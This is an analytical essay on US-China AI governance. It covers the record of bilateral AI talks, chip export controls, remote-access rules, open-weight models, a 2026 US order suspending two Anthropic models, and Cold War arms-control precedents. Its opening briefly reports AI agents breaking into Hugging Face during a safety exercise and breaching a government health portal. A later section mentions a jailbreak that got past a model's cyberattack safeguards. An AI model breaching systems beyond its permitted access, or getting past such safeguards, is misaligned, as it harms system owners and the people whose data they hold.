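By 2026 advocates could also point to real incidents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues for a channel between the US and Chinese governments because of the "catastrophic risks" of increasingly powerful models. In CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report on whether US-China relations over AI have reached a turning point, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says that Washington and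 Moscow worked together to prevent a nuclear war because neither wanted one. He says the same should be possible now because no country wants AI to take over.

Shared danger gives any two countries a reason to agree on rules, but advocates think rivals need them more because rivalry adds to the danger. A company or an army in a race tends to hide its failures, so the other side hears of them late and may mistake an accident for an attack. Rivalry also pushes people to decide quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits commanders on any side could come to rely on a machine's advice in wartime. CCTV relays a CNN report from September about an American patrol that had begun preparing to board a merchant ship because of intelligence that it carried nuclear material, before an officer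 checked again and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CCTV had an obvious interest in the story, but a mistake like this could be far more dangerous if the ship belonged to a rival's navy.

Rules that slow the race itself are much harder to agree on. Li Yan, who directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at a large Beijing think tank, described AI in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 as a typical prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking a rule whatever the other side does. Li argues that neither country will pause first because each fears losing ground in computing, military AI and industrial standards. Li proposes that they keep competing but warn each other of risks, report security incidents, and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour.

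Some of these rules avoid the dilemma. Neither government gains much by letting a machine decide to fire its nuclear missiles, so each has a reason to forbid it even if the other doesn't. Reporting incidents is riskier because a warning can reveal a weakness. Advocates of a thin common order are looking for rules that a government would lose little by keeping, and there may not be many.

Beijing has reasons both to cooperate on AI safety and to compete. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina, one contributor explains that Chinese officials fear American companies could build powerful cyber tools and deny them to China while Chinese telecoms and logistics systems stay exposed. That gives them a reason to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. But the same officials see AI agents as a chance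 to leap ahead, so they are likely to speed up deployment while they negotiate. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has similarly mixed aims. He told CNBC in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that a rule on human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

### The record since 2023

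The American and Chinese governments have been talking about AI for three years, with long gaps. They have usually published separate accounts of the talks, and American officials have often claimed more than China has confirmed.

| Meeting | Reported by both governments | Reported by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed the risks of AI | US: concern about China's misuse of AI. China: objections to American restrictions |
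| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons; both should develop military AI prudently | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | US: a "protocol" to keep AI models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November, and an incident channel | US: both sides will call the technology "super intelligence" |
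| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed the safety of AI | US: "joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions |

#### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI, much as Kissinger and Allison had urged a month earlier. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint statement. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, helped lead the American side.

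The two delegations in the earlier talks apparently wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the National Security Council and the State Department ran the American side and saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to treat them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated talks on climate change. If that is right, China has a reason to suspend AI talks when it wants to signal anger over another issue.

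Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi produced the only agreed rule on AI in the record, a commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts stated it in almost the same words. The rule leaves out much of what leads up to that decision, such as AI systems that might warn of an incoming attack or suggest targets. It required little change from the United States, which had already made human control its policy in 2022. Neither government offered the other a way to verify compliance.

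Trump took office two months later. In 2025 his diplomats voted against the UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems that use AI, so it is unclear how far his administration stands by the Lima statement. In CCTV's chronology, the next step after Lima is Trump's visit to Beijing, eighteen months later.

#### Beijing and Washington

Bessent announced the first result of that visit. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the leaders had agreed to talks between the two governments. Malay Mail (2026) presented this as confirmation of Bessent's account. Guo did confirm the talks, but his remarks in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree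 on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) do not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

Trade negotiators ran the talks, which began in September. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and discussed AI alongside trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, citing the commerce ministry in Beijing, reports that the two sides set up the AI dialogue within their existing mechanism for trade consultations and counted these talks as its "first session". The two governments had in effect started again, with finance and trade officials replacing the security officials who had led for the United States in Geneva.

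At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The agreement that followed is still the most substantial on which both governments' texts match. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the next day that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and establish a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But the text on AI was short, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not tell which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would have to tell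 each other.

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The reply was polite but did not agree to the term, and the ministry's own statement kept to "artificial intelligence".

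Accounts differed on whether the channel existed yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was already running, and CCTV called it a regular and institutionalised arrangement. But shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Mint, Bessent still listed setting up a direct channel among the aims of the talks, along with preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. Bessent leads the American side, so his account is probably more reliable, and the two governments seem to have agreed to a channel well before they had a working one.

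#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account from Xinhua, as given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

Trump gave several versions of what he and Xi had agreed. He told NBC that they both thought guardrails were good, "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report relayed by HuffPost Greece. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety reasons and would work out sensible rules together, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. On 20 November he told reporters in Washington that "we're going to do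 some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. A day earlier, Trump had rejected "globalist regulation" in front of the other Asia-Pacific leaders. The two positions are compatible if, as "the two of us" suggests, he objects only to rules that countries other than the US and China help write.

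Bessent made the most specific claim. He told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A rule on any military decision would cover a drone choosing its target, while one on major operations might cover only the order that starts a war. Either would go well beyond Lima, where the leaders promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons and agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

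China does not appear to have confirmed the military rule. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi's words about human control, as Global Times reports them, could cover armies but do not mention them. Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump, so his account is not hearsay, and nothing Xi said contradicts it. But the American accounts in May and September also went further than the Chinese ones, and it is hard to hold one party to a commitment that only the other has announced. For now it is safest to treat the rule as something Bessent says the two leaders agreed to.

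On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "peace declaration" that reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report, lists its main points, which include UN reform, fuel supplies and immunity for state officials in international courts. The report mentions AI only in connection with Trump's separate remarks about guardrails. If the three leaders had been ready to put a rule on military AI in writing, they could easily have included it in the declaration, though Russia's presence may have made that harder.

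Another round of the AI dialogue was also due by the end of November under the September agreement. Bessent expected to advance it in Shenzhen, but the Global Times and AsiaOne reports on the leaders' meeting do not describe a separate session.

### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a sceptic at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to work on the National Security Council, told a panel that September's modest results may already be near the most that the relationship can accommodate. According to VOA, he reasoned that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. A country far behind might give up its ambitions in exchange for safety, and one far ahead might be generous.

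The two governments may also lack the information that a channel is supposed to carry. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers will tame artificial intelligence"), an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no American federal law requires companies to report safety incidents to the government. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, and some lack the necessary technical skills.

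Past crises strengthen the sceptics' case. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military meetings. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that Beijing had declined a call from the US defence secretary. Both times, the two countries had lines of communication that China chose not to use. If Beijing sees AI talks as one more pillar of the relationship, as Geopolitechs suggests, it could also refuse to use them in a crisis.

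Advocates of regular contact mostly accept that the results are small. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) acknowledge that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis. McGuire himself says that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces suspicion without limiting what either side may build. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a Washington consultancy, thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

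So the two camps disagree less about the present than about whether contact will produce results. The past three years partly support each view. The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden, although the Lima statement followed within six months. In 2026 the two governments moved quickly by diplomatic standards, from a general promise in May to an agreed channel in September. They also kept talking through a serious quarrel. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the leaders met three days later as planned. Talks that could not survive chip controls would have very little value, though a crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test.

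The arrangement may depend on the two men who made it. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The dialogue is also part of trade negotiations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for AI safety will also be fighting over tariffs.

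Two countries are also too few to make an international order in Mearsheimer's sense, which must include all the great powers. Russia is not part of the AI talks, and the other governments in Pax Silica and WAICO have no say in them. This is a serious gap in efforts to keep nuclear weapons under human control, since seven other countries have such weapons. It matters less for frontier models, which so far come mainly from American and Chinese companies, though open-weight versions spread well beyond the two countries.

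Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects the tariff cuts and the fate of the truce to come up, and does not mention AI. Still, the meeting is the next obvious chance for Trump to explain what he means by "joint guardrails", and for China to confirm or qualify what Bessent said about military decisions.

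## Can AI technology be divided?

Separate technology is the first condition for parallel orders. In her September essay for Caixin Global, García-Herrero asks which layers of the AI stack could stay divided. She starts with the internet, where governments built barriers on the surface, such as China's Great Firewall, but left the underlying network whole because a network becomes more valuable as it reaches more people. AI need not follow that pattern, since a few suppliers control some of its layers and nobody controls others. She therefore expects an asymmetric split, in which chips and data centres divide but models continue to move between the two sides.

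She thinks this would combine the drawbacks of separating with those of staying connected. Companies would pay for duplicate infrastructure and two sets of standards, but neither government would gain the security meant to justify the cost. A September commentary on the Armenian site Mitk makes much the same argument and adds that the division would not stop attacks by AI agents, since a swarm released on one side could hit networks on both.

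### Chips

The supply chain for the most advanced chips has very few alternatives. Nvidia designs most AI processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that use it. A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside it that deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of that memory. According to an analysis published by the Washington International Trade Association, memory and machinery are chokepoints because AI could not function without them. South Korea and the Netherlands both belong to Pax Silica.

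Export controls use such chokepoints by requiring sellers to get a government licence. In August 2022, according to Brookings, the US Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to Chinese customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then tried to stop China from making equivalent chips. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes its December 2024 package, which also covered high-bandwidth memory. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, but the ban had shown that the American side depends on China for materials at the bottom of the stack.

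The Netherlands has never let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese factories use an older generation and expose the same layer of a chip several times, which takes longer and produces more defects. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Anthropic estimated that Huawei would have four per cent of Nvidia's computing capacity in 2026. Kessler runs the export controls and Anthropic wants them tightened, so neither is neutral. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips after failed runs on Huawei's may be better evidence, because a Chinese company had strong political reasons to stay with Huawei.

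American policy has moved in different directions. Fudan University notes that a House committee has advanced the MATCH Act, which would bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with Washington's. Yet in January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), an outside laboratory must check each shipment, buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

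Washington cleared H200 sales to Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com hours before the Beijing summit, according to a Reuters report cited by the Italian outlet Decode39. Beijing did not rush to take up the offer. Murphy, an analyst at the think tank CEPA, told Decode39 that China, at least officially, saw no need to buy the chips at scale and preferred to develop its own. So the Chinese government also wants separate hardware, and may want it more consistently than the American government does.

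Whether the chokepoints keep the United States in control depends on how long they last. Alex Capri (2026) argues in *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure* that the country will stay dominant as long as it controls AI's underlying infrastructure. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against relying on that condition. It accuses American strategists of fixating on their current advantages and neglecting how China will use its own strengths as the technology changes.

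### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time in a foreign data centre, sending its data and code there, and bringing home the trained model. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for Chinese companies.

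Washington closed this route in two steps. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence to buy advanced chips, wherever the subsidiaries are located (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The requirement dated from 2023, but companies had become unsure about it after the Trump administration decided not to enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. The May guidance covered only purchases, and a second rule, which took effect on 19 November, covers rentals.

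The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how it works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score near 16,000. The threshold is therefore

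12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips,

the same figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100. On 750 chips, the run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A Chinese company could therefore train a model of that size abroad while staying under the threshold, though frontier training runs have grown a great deal since. It could not rent 750 chips in each of several linked centres, because the rule adds them together.

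BIS relies on data centres to know their customers. An exporter must obtain records of the centre's checks on who owns or controls its clients, and if the centre refuses, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes. Centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to say how many will comply. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, so online shops and social media can still use it for that purpose.

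These controls do not match the division between Pax Silica and WAICO. They apply to companies from about two dozen countries, including the WAICO signatories Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran, but not Brazil or Serbia. Brazil and Singapore fall under the new licence requirement for five countries, which exempts only chips going to American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for approved entities, and that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule. Singapore, Israel and the Emirates had all signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before BIS released the rule.

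It also discourages partners from buying the alternative. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A country that obeys the warning and can't get an American licence has no advanced chips.

### Open-weight models and distillation

Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but not the files of an open-weight model. According to the Mitk commentary, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to September 2026. Downloads are a better measure of interest than of use, because one engineer may download the same model many times and never use it.

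Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach models from many companies, measure use more directly. AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, a newsletter of August 2026, reports that Chinese models' weekly share of the text American firms processed there rose from about 11 per cent before February to more than 30 per cent, with a peak of 46 per cent. These models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than their leading American equivalents. OpenRouter probably attracts developers who shop around on price, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the Chinese share of the whole American market is likely to be lower. It is still remarkable that American companies build on Chinese models in any quantity while their government treats China as the rival.

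Users give up some quality for the price. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. According to Fudan University, Anthropic warned in a May paper that distillation and the loopholes it wants closed could cut the gap to only a few months. A lag of half a year hardly matters for most office work, but it could matter a great deal for a model that can help someone break into computer systems. If the lag holds, governments may have only months after an American company discovers a dangerous capability before anyone can download something similar.

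Distillation is one reason to expect the gap to stay narrow, because a developer needs only the stronger model's answers, not its weights. The Mitk commentary reports that in June the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's Fable model this way. Anthropic had put Fable on general sale only that month, so if the accusation is right, the copying took weeks at most.

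García-Herrero slightly overstates the case in arguing that no government can police the practice because it leaves almost no trace. A seller can notice suspicious patterns in its own records, which is presumably how American companies come to accuse Chinese ones. But the finished model, which is all that a regulator in a third country could inspect, contains hardly any evidence.

Her wider claim, that models cannot be split as chips can, is also doubtful, because a government that cannot keep files out can still decide what its ministries, banks and power companies may run. Chen Liang, a professor at Singapore Management University, thinks it highly probable that both powers will require domestic models for critical, commercial and telecommunications infrastructure, according to SMU. Software has split this way before. After Washington blacklisted Huawei, Google stopped supplying it with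 Android, and Huawei built its own operating system, HarmonyOS. In 2022 Beijing told government agencies and state-backed companies to replace foreign computers within two years and to phase out Windows, Brookings reports. More recently, the Mitk commentary says, China's industry ministry warned in July of "backdoor" risks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Alibaba banned it company-wide.

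So far the separation of models is one-sided. Leading American companies do not offer their models in China, and Beijing has not approved foreign ones for public use, but anyone in America can download a Chinese model. García-Herrero thinks Singapore could not ban Chinese models without hollowing out its economy. That seems right for a small trading state whose companies choose their own tools, but less so for the American and Chinese governments, which buy a great deal of software themselves.

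### The June order against two Anthropic models

Closed models are much easier to cut off than open ones, as the US government showed on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day instead of trying to sort users by nationality.

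Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or bypass the safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks. The demonstration the company saw turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic said that recalling products on such grounds across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It still supported letting governments block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

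The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He seems to have meant that the system serves the country's interests, whereas AI researchers use the word to mean that a system does what people intend.

The order showed foreign customers their dependence on the United States. It applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese army laboratory, and countries that had signed the Pax Silica Declaration were not exempt. AI Central reports that Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the ban and expected to save millions of dollars. It also links the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter to the ban. The timing only partly supports that link, because the 11 per cent baseline is from before February, four months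 before the order. The models' low prices would also have drawn developers anyway. Customers could still use American AI during the ban, since Anthropic's other models stayed online.

American technology companies disagreed about open models. On 22 July, 179 start-ups asked the White House to preserve their access to Chinese open-weight models. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter from Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity that defended open-weight development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter restrictions because Chinese models could help with military superiority or with biological and cyber attacks. Each company's position suits its business, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells a closed competitor to them.

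These events suggest that the asymmetric thesis needs correcting, because the division does not run neatly between hardware and software. If a model stays on its owner's servers, the owner can withdraw it in an afternoon, faster than any shipment of chips, but a published model cannot be withdrawn at all. The legal tools reflect this difference only loosely. The November rule abolished the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, which BIS had never enforced and which exempted open-weight models. Washington now has no standing control on models, but it has shown that it can impose one by letter.

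### Standards

García-Herrero expects two sets of standards, and Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* describes Chinese standards spreading along with cheap Chinese AI and hardware. The standards now in use support these views less than the chip controls do. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as a national standard in 2024, and American companies including Microsoft and Anthropic are certified under it. Alibaba and Baidu support the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in late 2024 for connecting models to other software. Chinese engineers also use PyTorch, a model-building toolkit created by Meta, although Baidu and Huawei promote their own toolkits.

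China and the United States differ in how they regulate AI content. China's limits on "illegal and negative" training data have no American counterpart, and since September 2025 a mandatory Chinese standard has required labels on AI-generated text, images and sound. The two countries also clearly differ in chip software, and export controls widen that gap every year that Chinese developers have to write for Huawei's platform instead of Nvidia's. Outside these two areas, most of the divergence is predicted and has not yet happened. A committee that both countries attend can keep producing common texts long after their trade relations have worsened.

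### Which layers are separate

A layer of AI technology is separate only if the American side and China can each manage without the other.

| Layer | American side without China | China without the American side |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | No, because China refines most of them | Largely |
| Chips | Yes, given the minerals | Only with fewer and weaker chips |
| Data centres | Yes | At home, though its companies also rent abroad |
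| Models | Yes, at a higher price, but many firms use Chinese ones | Yes, with some help from distillation |
| Applications | Yes | Yes |
| Standards | Mostly shared, except for content and chip software | Mostly shared, except for content and chip software |

Applications are the only layer of AI that has clearly divided, and censorship had split them before the current models existed. Yadav (2026), in *Global AI*, finds that applications have spread around the world, while computing power, frontier research and investment have become concentrated in a few countries. Policy is pushing hardest to divide chips, but they have not yet split into separate systems. A chokepoint works only while the other side needs what passes through it, so as long as American controls hurt China, the two countries share one chip system, and Washington controls access to it. García-Herrero argues that if China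 mastered advanced lithography, the chokepoint would vanish and hardware would divide further.

China may be some years away from making its own advanced AI chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that generates extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. China would also need to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. If the Shenzhen project succeeded, hardware would be the first layer below applications to shift toward China, though the American side would still need Chinese minerals.

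Models could separate much sooner, because developers or governments need only decide to stop releasing the weights, which requires no new machines. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. If other Chinese developers did the same, to earn more money or because Beijing ordered it, foreigners could use new Chinese models only through servers that the developers or Beijing could shut off. Users abroad would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind with each new release.

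## What earlier rival orders agreed on

Even if hardware or models separated, the two sides could still agree on security rules. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, and rival governments have since negotiated over cyberspace and the Moon. Some of these agreements worked much better than others, for reasons that are relevant to AI.

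### Nuclear weapons

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. The following June their governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up a direct link for use in "time of emergency". Each side looked after the equipment on its own territory and promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". According to FAS, the American negotiators wanted the link to be used mainly in crises that moved too fast for normal diplomacy.

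The hotline needed no inspectors because each side could see whether the other answered. The two governments used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 and modernised it under agreements of 1971, 1984 and 1988.

The hotline did not oblige either side to report anything. That came with the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which American and Soviet diplomats worked out alongside their talks on limiting strategic arms. They feared that a technical fault, a human error or a misread incident could start a war. Under the agreement, each government must:

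- tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war, and try to make the weapon harmless
- tell the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems, where this could create a risk of war
- announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction

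Urgent messages go over the hotline. The agreement has no expiry date and no provision for inspections. The parties could rely on self-interest, since a government whose weapon went off by accident would badly want its rival to know it was an accident.

A false alarm is different, because the government that had it can keep quiet. In November 1979 a training scenario running on an American command computer looked like a full-scale Soviet attack. After the incident became public, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. That incident became public only in the 1990s. The diplomats had just this sort of event in mind, but it is arguable whether either government broke the agreement by keeping quiet,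 since the duty applies only if an event could create a risk of war, and each government makes that judgement itself.

Advance notice of missile launches has a better record, probably because the other side's satellites and radar can detect a launch anyway. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) extended the duty to intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles generally. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian strategic arsenals, but said it would keep sending these notices. New START expired in February 2026.

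The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was more ambitious. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the negotiating conference in 1967, and the final treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while barring its other members from getting them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons, but they also had to satisfy the countries without them. Those countries kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and won a promise that everyone would negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Gibbons (2021) calls that promise a "watered down" response to their demands. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the non-nuclear members, while the nuclear powers accept inspection only where they choose to offer it.

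In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman compare the superpowers to a cartel. They could coerce a few holdouts, but only if most states complied voluntarily in return for benefits. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a review published by ISSF, thinks Coe and Vaynman understate the context, especially Soviet anxiety about a nuclear-armed West Germany. In both accounts, the rivals found it easier to restrict other countries than themselves.

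More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons and nine now have them, so the treaty has probably done a good deal to limit their spread. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea withdrew in 2003, and China stayed out until 1992. The treaty also needed support from the strongest states. *A subtle call to greatness* credits American diplomacy with winning its indefinite extension in 1995, when the United States had no equal. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the great powers is now eroding the whole system. Gibbons gives the example of Egypt, which has arranged Russian and Chinese help for its planned reactors even though it refuses to accept the IAEA's stricter inspections.

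In May 2026, Bessent announced a "protocol" on keeping powerful AI models from non-state actors. It would resemble the NPT, because the two leading countries would be restricting everyone else. The many governments that want access to AI would probably ask for something in return, as the non-nuclear states did.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons by forbidding states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. His advisers considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable in battle, and cheap enough that poorer countries might copy them. In 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a single treaty for biological and chemical weapons, and it and the United States again submitted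 identical drafts.

The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where both states that drafted it had a veto. The Americans accepted this because they had given up the weapons anyway and thought a cheat would gain little.

Soviet leaders saw more value in biological weapons, and in the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that became part of a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the US government suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

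Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. Without inspections, the United States could not prove him wrong, so their absence hurt the complying side too. Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the result in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and defence laboratories.

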